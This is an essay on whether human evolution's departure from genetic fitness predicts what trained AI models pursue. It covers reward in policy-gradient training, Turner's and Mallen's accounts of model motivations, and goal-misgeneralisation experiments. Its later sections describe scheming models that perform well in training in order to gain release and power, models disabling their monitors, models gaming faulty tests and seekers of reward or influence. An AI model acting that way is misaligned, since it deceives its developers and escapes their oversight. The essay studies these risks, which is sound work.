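Sotala accepts that birth rates have fallen, but denies that the link between human motives and reproduction has broken. Yudkowsky places that break late in human history, when a burst of technology that included contraception undid many ancestral arrangements at once. Sotala replies that a desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants. Children need years of care to survive, so people must also have wanted to have children and look after them. These desires have always competed with others, and circumstances have always affected which ones people acted on.

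Much of the evidence that parents controlled family size before modern contraception comes from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey by David Lancy. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children because a family on the move could carry and feed only so many. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, where women commonly had several short affairs before settling down, 54 of 141 recorded births (38%) ended in infanticide. One of Sotala's critics suspects that these cases are extreme, which seems likely, but even much lower rates would support the claim. Birth spacing is further evidence. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a recent review, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are many predators, and so conceive the next one later.

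These practices show that humans adjust family size to circumstances, but not whether doing so raised or lowered their fitness at the time. A forager who abandons one baby so that two older children survive may end up with more descendants, as a behavioural ecologist would predict. The Swedish data show that adjusting family size does not increase fitness now.

Sotala also borrows a suggestion from the economist Robin Hanson that wealth is returning people to the attitudes of foragers. Foragers supposedly wanted few children because children were a burden, while farmers wanted many because children worked. If so, modern families are small because of the same motives that kept forager families small. But the premise about foragers and farmers is less certain than Sotala makes it sound. Bentley, Jasieńska and Goldberg (1993) discuss a large sample of subsistence societies, compiled by Campbell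 and Wood, that suggested no significant difference in fertility between the two groups, and the question is still disputed.

One of the commenters spotted a bigger problem: forager societies did not have fertility below replacement, at least not for long. A Population of a million that shrank by 15% each generation would be down to about 1,500 after forty generations, or roughly a thousand years. Even if rich city-dwellers weigh having children as foragers did, the result is now a fertility rate that no ancestral population could have sustained.

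Sotala replies in the discussion that the decline is recent and may not last, and that it matters less than the fact that most individuals still want children. As evidence, Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, and concludes that the other 78% either have or want them. Because the 78% comes from subtraction, it would include people who are undecided and parents who hadn't wanted the children they have. It's probably still true that most people want children. But wanting children isn't the same as wanting as many descendants as possible, and someone who wants two and stops at two has fulfilled the first desire without pursuing the second.

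Another commenter argues that people keep the drives that selection gave them, but that those drives now contribute much less to reproduction than they used to. Sotala concedes this but rejects the stronger claim that humans have ended up doing something their ancestors wouldn't recognise. A tribal warrior might despise office work, but would understand wanting respect, and would probably cheer for doctors who wiped out a disease.

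### Why contraception still made a difference

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects that infanticide is no substitute for contraception, because a woman who kills a newborn has already faced the risks of pregnancy and used an enormous amount of food and energy on it. Gwern calls infanticide about the worst form of birth control short of the woman's own death, and says this is why contraception has large effects wherever it arrives.

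A commenter replies that pregnancy was less deadly than Gwern implies, citing a German midwife who recorded one maternal death in 350 births. At that rate, a woman who gives birth six times has a 1.7% chance of dying from one of the births. But one midwife's record can't represent all of history, and even a pregnancy that goes well burdens the mother for most of a year. Sotala concedes that the two methods aren't equivalent.

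Older forms of contraception weaken Gwern's objection slightly. Jacob Cannell, a contributor to LessWrong, notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. If these had worked well and been common, the pill would have been a smaller change.

Gwern's argument is the stronger one. Infanticide shows that people have long been willing to limit their families, but how often they do so depends on how hard it is. When avoiding a child meant going through a pregnancy and then killing the baby, the desire for sex produced a great many unplanned children. It produces far fewer when contraception costs a few pence. Sotala is right that the desires are old, but they can lead to new results because avoiding a child has become so much easier.

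### The sperm-donor objection

Gwern also objects that people do not have genetic fitness as a goal. A man can donate sperm repeatedly to several banks and father children whom other people will raise. If he would otherwise have two children, another 200 would increase his reproduction by 10,000%. A planner who cared about fitness would not need an evolved urge to donate. He could read about sperm banks, work out the consequences and start this week. Almost no one does, even after reading Gwern's comment.

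Cost is a weak excuse for not donating sperm. A commenter estimates that donating privately by overnight post costs about $125 per attempt, with a 10% chance of pregnancy each cycle. At that rate, each pregnancy costs $1,250 on average, and a hundred would cost $125,000, which is less than common estimates of the cost of raising one American child. Recipients often pay the postage anyway.

*Ethical sperm donation*, an essay on Gwern's website, quotes Wendy Kramer, the founder of a registry that connects sperm donors with their offspring, who has met men with more than 200 children. The men were shocked to find out. Measured by genetic fitness, they are among the most successful people alive, but they don't seem to have been trying to have so many children.

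Not every man could follow them, since the number of women who want a donor is limited and men on average can't father more children than women bear. But if most men were seeking fitness, they would compete for the few donor places, and sperm banks could charge them high fees. Instead, according to the online supplement, the banks pay the donors. By contrast, competition for places at famous universities is fierce, and parents will pay a great deal for a small improvement in their child's odds of admission.

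Sotala answers that the environment in which human desires evolved had no sperm banks. Selection could not have favoured donating to them, so the fact that men don't donate needs no further explanation.

This explains the behaviour well, but accepting it means accepting Gwern's point about goals. The ancestral environment had no supermarkets either, yet hungry people used them at once because they wanted food and could see that supermarkets had it. Someone with a goal will use a new means to it as soon as he understands what it does. A man who doesn't donate to a sperm bank because his ancestors never encountered one is executing adaptations, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect, rather than pursuing fitness.

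Sotala can concede this because the essay claimed only that people pursue things selection favoured, like sex and the welfare of the children they know, not that they pursue fitness itself. But the concession does weaken the suggestion that there has been "no breakage" between what evolution "intended" and what people do. A desire to raise children and a desire to spread genes used to lead to much the same behaviour, but they no longer do, and nearly everyone acts on the desire to raise children.

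A planner who cared only about genetic fitness would accept losing his wife in exchange for 200 donor children, since the loss would mean only two or three fewer offspring. Some people object that having so many donor children might harm a man's marriage, but this planner would mind that only to the extent that it reduced his number of offspring. A man who minds it more than that also cares about something other than fitness.

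Soares makes the same point with hypothetical choices. Suppose a surgeon offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that found safe places with plenty of food more reliably, without changing your chances of attracting a partner. Soares would refuse and expects you would too. The supplement describes a treatment that would replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, preventing every illness without changing the child's personality. It predicts that parents would hesitate at first and then accept, because they love their children and not their children's genomes.

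These are guesses about hypothetical medicine, so they are weaker evidence than the sperm-bank evidence. They are well designed, though, because a healthy child ordinarily both satisfies the parents' affections and helps spread their genes, and the DNA treatment separates the two. Similarly, feeding a squirrel all year would help show whether it buries nuts to prepare for winter or because it has an urge to bury them.

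An essay replying to Soares, since marked *Deprecated* in its title, argues that some people do maximise their fitness. It counts anyone who makes a best attempt as a maximiser, even a mediocre one who relies on proxies for the real target. By that standard a squirrel probably qualifies, and the term no longer distinguishes people who want to spread their genes from people who merely do so. The essay's author ends up confused about what a maximiser is. A few people may well care about their genes for their own sake. The supplement allows for them, but suggests that some may really be trying to beat other people, and would compete just as happily over children without DNA.

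### Scoring people, genes or the species

Cannell thinks that all of this misses the point. If evolution has anything like a score, it is the number of copies of the genes that define a species, and by that score humans have done extremely well. Cannell sets the expected score for a great ape species at 1 and puts the human score at more than 10,000. Cannell would count it as a failure if a species became intelligent, lost interest in reproduction and died out. Some such species might have left ruins, such as the remains of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs, but nobody has found any.

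Cannell admits that this evidence is biased, since a species that had died out in this way wouldn't be around to discuss it. The absence of ruins only partly makes up for that, because it is evidence only about other species on Earth. As far as anyone knows, none of those became intelligent enough to run the risk, which leaves humans as the only case.

Soares's claim that people regularly trade fitness against other things doesn't contradict any of this, since Soares and Cannell disagree about what to count. Cannell thinks that some people consciously pursue fitness, but grants that evolution didn't build human minds to pursue only that. Cannell thinks a mind built that way would probably have been a "stupid failure of a design".

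TekhneMakre, one of Cannell's critics on LessWrong, replies that selection promotes genes that increase their *share*, not their number of copies. They imagine a gene A that helps its carriers slightly but harms the whole species, and a gene B that does the reverse. A resembles the allele for trunks, which turned bushes into trees. For B, suppose that a carrier has 1.9 + *x* offspring and a non-carrier has 2 + *x*, where *x* is the share of the population with the gene. If everyone carried B, everyone would have 2.9 offspring, and if no one did, everyone would have 2. But carriers always have 0.1 fewer offspring than non-carriers, so B disappears.

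Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger units, so a species in which A does too much damage loses out to others. That happens, but a gene can take over a species long before the species competes with another, and TekhneMakre is right that most selection takes place within species. TekhneMakre also accuses Cannell of choosing the score after seeing the result. Any search looks successful if its aim is defined afterward as whatever it produced.

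But TekhneMakre's measure has the odd consequence that humanity as a whole can't succeed or fail. Shares always add up to 100%, so average relative fitness is 1 whether humanity is flourishing or dying out. Success and failure are possible only for particular genes, or for particular people when we compare the offspring they have with the offspring they could have had.

| What one counts | Period | Result |
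|---|---|---|
| A person's children, against the number possible | One lifetime | Far below the maximum for almost everyone |
| The shares of alleles within the species | A few generations | Some rise and others fall, with no overall score |
| The number of human beings, against other apes | Tens of thousands of years | Enormous success |
| The number of human beings from now on | Centuries | Unknown |

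The first row is the most direct evidence of what people want, because it compares the options they had with the ones they took. The success in the third row could have happened without anyone wanting it. The human population has grown so fast in the last two centuries mainly because fewer children died, and the people who built sewers and developed vaccines were trying to prevent disease. Cannell mentions better evidence about motives, such as the old nobility's obsession with bloodlines and the command to be fruitful and multiply. But a nobleman who wanted an heir to carry on the family name could stop after two sons, and the supplement notes that most tyrants never tried to use their power to father thousands of children.

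The last row depends partly on selection itself. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* predicted that fertility in rich countries would climb back above replacement, because people who inherit a tendency to have large families pass it on to more descendants. The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of the speed. With an illustrative average of 1.7 children, standard deviation of 1.3 and heritability of 0.1, the selection differential is the variance divided by the average, or 1.3² ÷ 1.7, which is about 1 child. Multiplying this by the heritability gives a rise of about 0.1 children per generation, so fertility would take about four generations, or more than a century, to get from 1.7 to 2.1.

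Customs and prices change much faster than that. The forecast treated a small rise in birth rates as the start of the recovery, but birth rates have since kept falling. A recovery also wouldn't necessarily make people care about their genes. Gwern expects that, after enough millennia with sperm banks, men would be born craving babies and would queue up to donate. A commenter on Cannell's essay suggests that selection would instead favor men who tend to forget their condoms.

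## What reward does in the equations of training

A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* applies Sotala's claim to AI training. The commenter says that reward measures how strongly each round of training changes a model, and isn't what training selects for. The claim is about equations, so we can test it on a small case.

### Reinforcing one action at a time

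A trained model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy-gradient methods let the model act, score the result, and make the sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward. The simplest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the algorithms that popularised this kind of training for language models include REINFORCE and two related methods, PPO and GRPO.

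Let π(*a*) be the probability of action *a* and *R*(*a*) its reward. The expected reward is

*J* = Σ π(*a*) *R*(*a*)

To increase *J*, a training program needs its gradient ∇*J*, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises *J* fastest. The reward for an action doesn't depend on the parameters, so ∇*J* = Σ *R*(*a*) ∇π(*a*). This sum runs over every possible action, and a language model can write more replies than anyone could list. But the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π(*a*) = π(*a*) ∇log π(*a*), and

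∇*J* = Σ π(*a*) × *R*(*a*) ∇log π(*a*)

Each term now has the weight π(*a*), which makes the sum an average over the actions the model really takes. A program can estimate it by letting the model act. After each action, it changes the parameters *θ* by

Δ*θ* = *α* *R*(*a*) ∇log π(*a*)

where *α* is the step size, a small number that the developer chooses. *Off policy RL*, a set of online notes, uses the same trick with the logarithm.

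Suppose a model can take action A or action B and has a score for each, *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub>. It turns the scores into probabilities with a standard formula, π(A) = e<sup>*θ*<sub>A</sub></sup> ÷ (e<sup>*θ*<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>*θ*<sub>B</sub></sup>). Under the rule in *Reinforcement Learning*, an online course, A's score rises by *α* × (1 − π(A)) × reward if the model takes A, and falls by *α* × π(A) × reward if it takes B.

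Suppose the model takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns nothing. When the model takes A, A's score rises by 0.4*α*, and when it takes B, nothing changes. The average change in A's score is 0.6 × 0.4*α* = 0.24*α*, as in the first row of the table, which gives all changes in multiples of *α*.

| Probability of A | Rewards for A and B | Change in A's score if the model takes A | If it takes B | Average change | Standard deviation |
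|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 and 0 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 11 and 10 | +4.40 | −6.00 | +0.24 | 5.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 and −0.6 | +0.16 | +0.36 | +0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 and 1 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 1 and 0 | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | 0.001 |

Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the average change at 0.24*α*, because the extra reward strengthens A and B in amounts that cancel out. On average, only the difference between the rewards matters. But each step is much larger and favours whichever action the model took, so training becomes about 26 times noisier. Developers reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, such as a running average of recent rewards, as *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* recommends. The third row shows the result of subtracting the average reward, 10.6, from rewards of 11 and 10.

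In the last row, the rewards are the same as in the first row, but the model already takes A almost every time, so the average change shrinks to 0.99 × 0.01*α*, or about 0.01*α*. The light allele's advantage over the average moth shrank in a similar way as the allele spread.

Doubling both rewards would double every change, exactly as doubling the step size would. In the moth example, by contrast, only the ratios between fitnesses mattered, so doubling them all would have had no effect.

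### Strength, direction and data

The commenter describes reward as a multiplier on the step size, which is accurate for the REINFORCE formula. When an action is one of a series, the multiplier is the sum of the rewards that follow it. A training round adds up the gradients for the actions the model took, weighted by these rewards. The commenter concludes that most of the information that shapes the model comes from the actions, not the reward function.

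Suppose a third action, C, would earn a reward of 1,000, but the model takes it only once in a million tries. A training run of a thousand tries has about one chance in a thousand of including C. In about 999 of every thousand such runs, the model never takes C, so C's reward has no effect.

But for the actions the model does take, reward sets the direction of a change as well as its size, so "strength" is too weak a word. A negative reward makes an action less likely. In the fourth row of the table, the model has the same policy and the same two actions as in the first, but the rewards are swapped and A becomes less likely. After the first few rounds, the actions the model takes also depend on which ones earned reward earlier, so the information in those actions comes partly from the reward function.

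The commenter also cites *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* as evidence. In offline training, a program learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything for itself. On many standard datasets, such programs learned safe and effective policies even from "wrong" rewards, such as zero for everything or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Many offline methods steer the policy away from actions missing from the records, so it keeps to familiar situations whatever the rewards are. A simulated one-legged robot learned to hop continuously, although many of the recorded robots fell over. Falling presumably led to situations that the recordings covered less well.

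The result doesn't carry over to REINFORCE. If every reward is zero, every update is zero and the model learns nothing. If A earns −1 and B earns 0, A's score falls by 0.24*α* on average, so the model learns to avoid the action it should prefer. The offline result is therefore evidence that recorded behaviour can outweigh reward in cautious methods that imitate that behaviour. One critic replies that developers want AI systems to do new things, and a method that avoids anything new won't give them those abilities. That seems right for the most ambitious systems, though many useful ones only need to do familiar things reliably.

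### What the algorithm climbs

The larger problem for the commenter's slogan is that REINFORCE was derived as a way to increase expected reward, *J*. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the gradient of expected return is proportional to the average of the REINFORCE updates.

In the two-action case with rewards of 1 and 0, an average step raises A's score by 0.24*α* and lowers B's by the same amount. The probability of A, which here equals the expected reward, rises by about 0.115*α*. With a step size of 0.1, it goes from 0.6 to 0.611. Apart from noise, small steps keep raising expected reward until no small change would raise it further. That point may be a local maximum, with much higher expected reward possible elsewhere. Even so, it is fair to call expected reward the algorithm's target.

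It doesn't follow that reward is the trained model's target. The model in the example consists of two scores, neither of which represents reward. After training stops, it will keep choosing A at the rate it last reached, even if the developer makes B the better choice. The slogan is therefore accurate about this model, though wrong about the algorithm that trained it.

The same ambiguity arises when researchers use reward to describe people and animals. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes it as a puzzle, because reward must be both simple enough to serve as an innate signal for updating behaviour and something that an agent tries to achieve. REINFORCE guarantees only that reward updates behaviour, not that the agent tries to achieve it.

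### Turner's case against reward as a model's goal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a similar argument a year before Sotala's essay, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner's essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. It predicts that training will not usually produce agents whose main goal is reward. Turner says he still believed the opposite when he finished a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

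In one of the essay's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is dealing with rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens those computations. Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since no past update has strengthened thoughts about getting updates. The robot also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to keep pressing it, and it would then put away less rubbish. Turner thinks that people similarly avoid hard drugs because they care about things like their dogs, and addiction would make them stop caring.

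Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes in a footnote, adds that the robot might still want control of the button so that nobody could change its goals. Turner's argument concerns the robot's motive and therefore offers little reassurance that the robot will leave the button to its owner.

Turner argues that selection for high reward is equally selection for whatever reliably goes with reward. This is a reply to the obvious objection that training selects agents with high reward, so it should select agents that want reward. As with the red doors in the maze, training equally favours agents that want reward, agents that want the goal and agents that want something that coincides with the goal. Turner also uses the second step of the argument from evolution, that human beings don't pursue genetic fitness, to reduce a fear about AI. If the training signal is a flawed reward that would be dangerous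 to maximise, a model's failure to pursue it is partly good news.

One objection is that an agent might think "putting this away will lead to reward" early in training and have that thought strengthened. Turner replies by asking why it wouldn't think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue", if it happens to work in a blue room. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in varied training the walls change from room to room, while reward goes with success in all of them. Turner partly concedes this elsewhere in the essay. An agent that learns to solve mazes and write sonnets has separate skills for each, but thinking about reward could help with both, so training might strengthen it more often. But wanting to do well at each task would also help everywhere, and Turner points out that training selects just as strongly for that.

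Some algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good every situation is and repeatedly updates each entry using the values of the situations that can follow it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, these updates would eventually raise the value of being at your front door, and the policy would be to go and get the drug. Such proofs assume that the algorithm takes account of every situation and action. A real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the proofs don't apply to it.

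Turner allows that some people care about reward for its own sake and that most care a little. Unless they were very hungry, most people would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Turner therefore expects capable agents to have some weaker desire for reward alongside their main goals. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't use a model of the world to plan ahead.

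### A policy that learns to follow reward

Gwern, who raised the sperm-donor objection, thinks that even the limited claim is wrong. He explains why with a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with one arm that pays out more often than the other. A developer uses REINFORCE to train a simple network that takes no input and only chooses left or right. If the left arm is better, the network learns to choose left. If the arms then switch places, it keeps choosing left until further training gradually reverses this, so Gwern agrees with Turner about this network.

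Now suppose the developer trains a network with a memory, feeds it the history of its own choices and rewards, and occasionally swaps which arm gives the reward. After training, the developer freezes the parameters and swaps the arms again. The network chooses the old arm perhaps five times, gets nothing, and abruptly switches to the other one. During training, it learned a procedure for finding the better arm.

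An invented example shows where a number like five could come from. Suppose the better arm pays 80% of the time and the worse arm 20%, and the chance of a recent swap is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. A loss is four times as likely on the worse arm, so each loss in a row multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After four losses the odds are 256 to 999, a probability of about 20%, and a sensible gambler stays with the same arm. After five they are 1,024 to 999, just better than even, and the gambler should switch. REINFORCE contains no model of swaps, but it can produce a network that acts as if it had one. If the machine also had a sign showing which arm was better, the network could learn to read the sign and switch arms before any loss occurs.

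Gwern again points to evolution, which cannot plan but has produced people who can plan how to win a game of Go. Gwern concludes that the way an algorithm works doesn't settle how the systems it trains will work. This is a sound objection to the argument that because REINFORCE doesn't plan for reward, nothing it trains will.

It is less clear how far this example counts against Turner. Turner's test is what an agent does when it can have the reward or the completed task but not both, and on a gambling machine getting the reward *is* the task. Gwern also points out that, after training, a developer could replace the network with a one-line rule that keeps the last choice while recent rewards add up to enough and otherwise switches arms. That rule is about as complicated as a thermostat, and few people would say the rule cares about reward. The example does show that a trained model can use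 reward as evidence and respond to it quickly. Finding out whether a model values reward itself would require separating reward from everything else the model might be after.

Some systems are designed to search for high-scoring outputs, however training shaped their networks. The Go program AlphaGo searched through possible moves and favoured those with the best estimated chance of winning. In a method called best-of-*n*, a developer has a language model write several answers and uses only the one that a scoring model rates highest. This procedure selects a high-scoring answer even if the language model itself doesn't aim for a high score.

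### What a language model already knows about reward

In December 2025 Turner withdrew one of the arguments for the 2022 position. The argument was roughly that reward could become an agent's main goal only if training strengthened thoughts about reward early on, before other goals took hold, but that an agent at the start of training doesn't know what reward is. It compared this to the way people come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system, if they ever do.

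This picture was reasonable for a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text (pretraining), including explanations of reinforcement learning and stories about machines that seize their reward buttons. The model can therefore already think about reward when reward training starts. Turner said in 2022 that the essay did not yet analyse the effect of pretraining, and later attributed this to not understanding language models well enough.

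In the REINFORCE arithmetic, reward can make a thought more common only if the model already has it sometimes. Let action A now be "think about what the grader will reward", and suppose that doing so earns one extra point. If the model never has this thought, the average change in A's score is 0 × 1 × *α* = 0, however useful the thought would have been. Pretraining can lead the model to have the thought one time in a hundred, and the average change is then 0.01 × 0.99*α*, or about 0.01*α*. The change grows as the thought becomes more common, and reaches 0.25*α* when the model has it half the time.

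Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022 but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training. Part of the continuing disagreement is over the term "reward hacking". People use it both when a model passes a programming test by writing the expected answers into its code and when a model tampers with the reward signal itself. Only the second clearly involves the motive Turner's essay was about. A model that cheats on a test may want reward, or may just want the test to pass. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" could be using reward as a means to something else.

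### Patterns that cause their own selection

Turner and Gwern each describe something that training could produce. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to compare such possibilities within one framework, the behavioral selection model. Its central idea is that patterns of thought gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads the training process to select them.

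A "cognitive pattern" here is any computation inside an AI that affects what it does, such as a tendency to reach for any rubbish in view. Its influence is how much it changes the AI's actions. In principle, one could measure this by disabling the part of the network responsible and seeing how much the probabilities of different actions change. A "motivation" is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a particular result. Mallen uses the word to predict behaviour and does not claim that the network has a separate part for each motivation.

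Mallen's main example is an AI that writes programs. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a grade from another model. To predict whether a motivation will spread, one draws a causal diagram from the AI's actions to its influence after release, and asks whether acting on the motivation would increase that influence. Suppose the AI wants a high reward figure to appear in the log file. If it edits the file, the reward that updates the network stays the same, so training doesn't favour the motivation. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass more tests, which raises both the logged figure and the real reward, and the motivation spreads. So whether training favours a motivation can depend on what the AI is able to do.

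The motivation that developers intend often does slightly worse than its rivals. Suppose one of ten tests contains a mistake. An AI that wants to write correct code passes nine. An AI that wants to pass as many tests as possible notices the faulty one, adds a special case for it and passes all ten. If we treat the two motivations like actions A and B, each with a probability of one half, the score for the second motivation rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 9)*α* = 0.25*α* on average. This is a simplification, because a network doesn't contain one number for each motivation, but it shows how an occasional faulty test can favour the wrong one. Developers can repair the test. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that special cases are allowed, so that it is following instructions when it uses one.

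### Three families that pass every test

Mallen identifies three families of motivation that could earn the highest possible reward in this example.

Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that directly causes selection, for its own sake. An AI that wants reward is the best-known kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), which Mallen also wrote, describes others that would act differently. One kind cares only about the return on its present action, which is the sum

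*G*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γr*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, giving up 1 point now for 1.1 points two steps later increases the total reward for the episode, but the later points are worth only 0.81 × 1.1 = 0.89 now. An AI that wants reward over the whole episode would make the trade, and one that wants return on its action would not. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case the two kinds behave in the same way, and training can't favour either. Another kind, the influence-seeker, wants its own way of thinking to keep shaping the AI's behaviour after release, and would give up reward for that.

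Schemers want something that being selected would help them get later. In Mallen's example, an AI wants there to be as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. It needs power to work towards this, it needs its developers to release it so that it can get power, and it needs to do well in training so that they will release it. Almost any long-term goal would lead to the same high scores in training.

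The third family is mixtures of narrower drives, which Mallen calls kludges. An AI with such a mixture might want to pass tests when writing code and to please people when chatting. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one drive for each might be enough. These mixtures are closest to what Turner expected, and the least predictable as a group. One such AI might behave much the same after release as in training, while another might have a drive that became dangerous once the AI had the chance to act on it.

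*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that all three families would behave identically in training if each were good enough at it, even cheating on the same tests. Under REINFORCE, the difference between their rewards would then be zero, and so would the average change. Their behaviour after release could still differ a great deal. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, whereas an AI with a habit of writing special cases for faulty tests would probably just write more of them.

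### What breaks the tie

When several motivations earn equal reward, other influences determine which one a model ends up with. Mallen calls these influences "implicit priors", by analogy with the probabilities a person assigns before seeing any evidence. The most familiar is pretraining. Many current models finish their reward training without discovering some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so they stay closer to the behaviour they learned from human text.

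The remaining priors favour different motivations. A network may need less capacity to represent one general aim than a long list of specialised ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers if each goal is about equally likely. But a schemer needs extra computation to work out each time that high reward will serve its distant goal. If this reasoning always leads to seeking high reward during training, training may remove the reasoning and leave an AI that simply wants high reward. Specialised drives need even less computation. Developers can also make the intended motivation easier to learn by describing it clearly to the model.

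Training on many different tasks may also favor general aims. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a toy mathematical model. Training strengthens a trick only in the task where it works, but it can strengthen thinking about reward in every task, provided that what the model learns in one task carries over to the next. Thinking about reward might also help a model find good strategies, so that it improves faster than its rivals even if it starts out behind.

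The priors can outweigh selection. If the intended motivation is 90 times as likely as reward-seeking before reward training, and training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 10, the intended motivation is still 9 times as likely afterwards. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, which is the model's main weakness for forecasting. It can rule out motivations that do badly in training, but it can't rank the rest unless someone measures the priors.

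### When developers choose between models

A company usually trains a model more than once before releasing it. Its staff test the model, and if they dislike what they find, they change the training and try again. This is a second round of selection, with different criteria from the first.

In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model a very high reward for doing something harmful. A model that only wants reward accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. Because the test exposes pure reward-seeking, that motivation is no longer among those most likely to survive. An influence-seeker or a schemer would refuse the offer, because it wants the developers to release it. Testing can therefore remove the more visible misbehaviour and leave a kind that is harder to detect.

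The outcome depends heavily on how developers respond to a bad test result. Redwood Research warns that if they train the model directly on its failures in honest tests, it may learn not to believe that the tests are honest. If they keep some tests out of training, they can continue to detect the problem, but they may still be detecting it when a competitor releases a product. Holding tests back is good advice, but companies in a race will find it hard to follow.

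*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the model omits what may be the main cause of an AI's motivations, its own reflection on what it wants. People's aims depend heavily on argument and culture as well as on selection among their ancestors, and AI systems that remember past work and pass messages to one another may develop in a similar way after release. The order of events in training could matter too. If an AI is caught and penalised the first few times it cheats, it may never try a subtler cheat that would have received more reward, and a diagram of which behaviours receive the most reward would then wrongly predict the subtler cheat.

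## Experiments on what trained models pursue

To find out what a trained model pursues, researchers need a situation in which the reward, the developers' intention and the model's old habits lead to different behaviour. Such situations are rare in ordinary training, because developers try to reward what they intend, and the model's habits are the behaviours that earned reward before. Researchers have created them for small video-game agents and, more recently, for large language models.

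### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiments. The researchers trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, but the levels differed in other ways, so the agent couldn't memorise a route. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

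They ran similar tests in other games and presented the results at a 2022 conference.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
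| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The agent in the last row earned reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so picking one up always helped. When keys became plentiful, the agent kept hoarding them, although this delayed its reward. Similarly, humans evolved a liking for sugar when it was scarce and kept it after sugar became plentiful.

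Langosco and colleagues call such cases goal misgeneralisation. Their definition requires that the model earn little reward in the new situation, and that its behaviour be more probable if it is an agent pursuing some goal than if it is a "device" following fixed rules. An agent that fell into the first pit would not qualify, because it would have lost its abilities as well as its goal.

Langosco and colleagues found that their *CoinRun* agent missed the coin a little less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have attracted it slightly. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained another *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, still got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the difference to their agent's better dodging.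 In one level, their agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly increased the agent's tendency to go for it. If running right touches a randomly placed coin by accident 55% of the time, an agent that ignores coins loses only 0.02 × 0.45, or about 0.9%, of the available reward in this setup. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

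The agent's behavior was harder to correct in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within a region near the corner, but the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Researchers still use this maze to test remedies. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simplified version.

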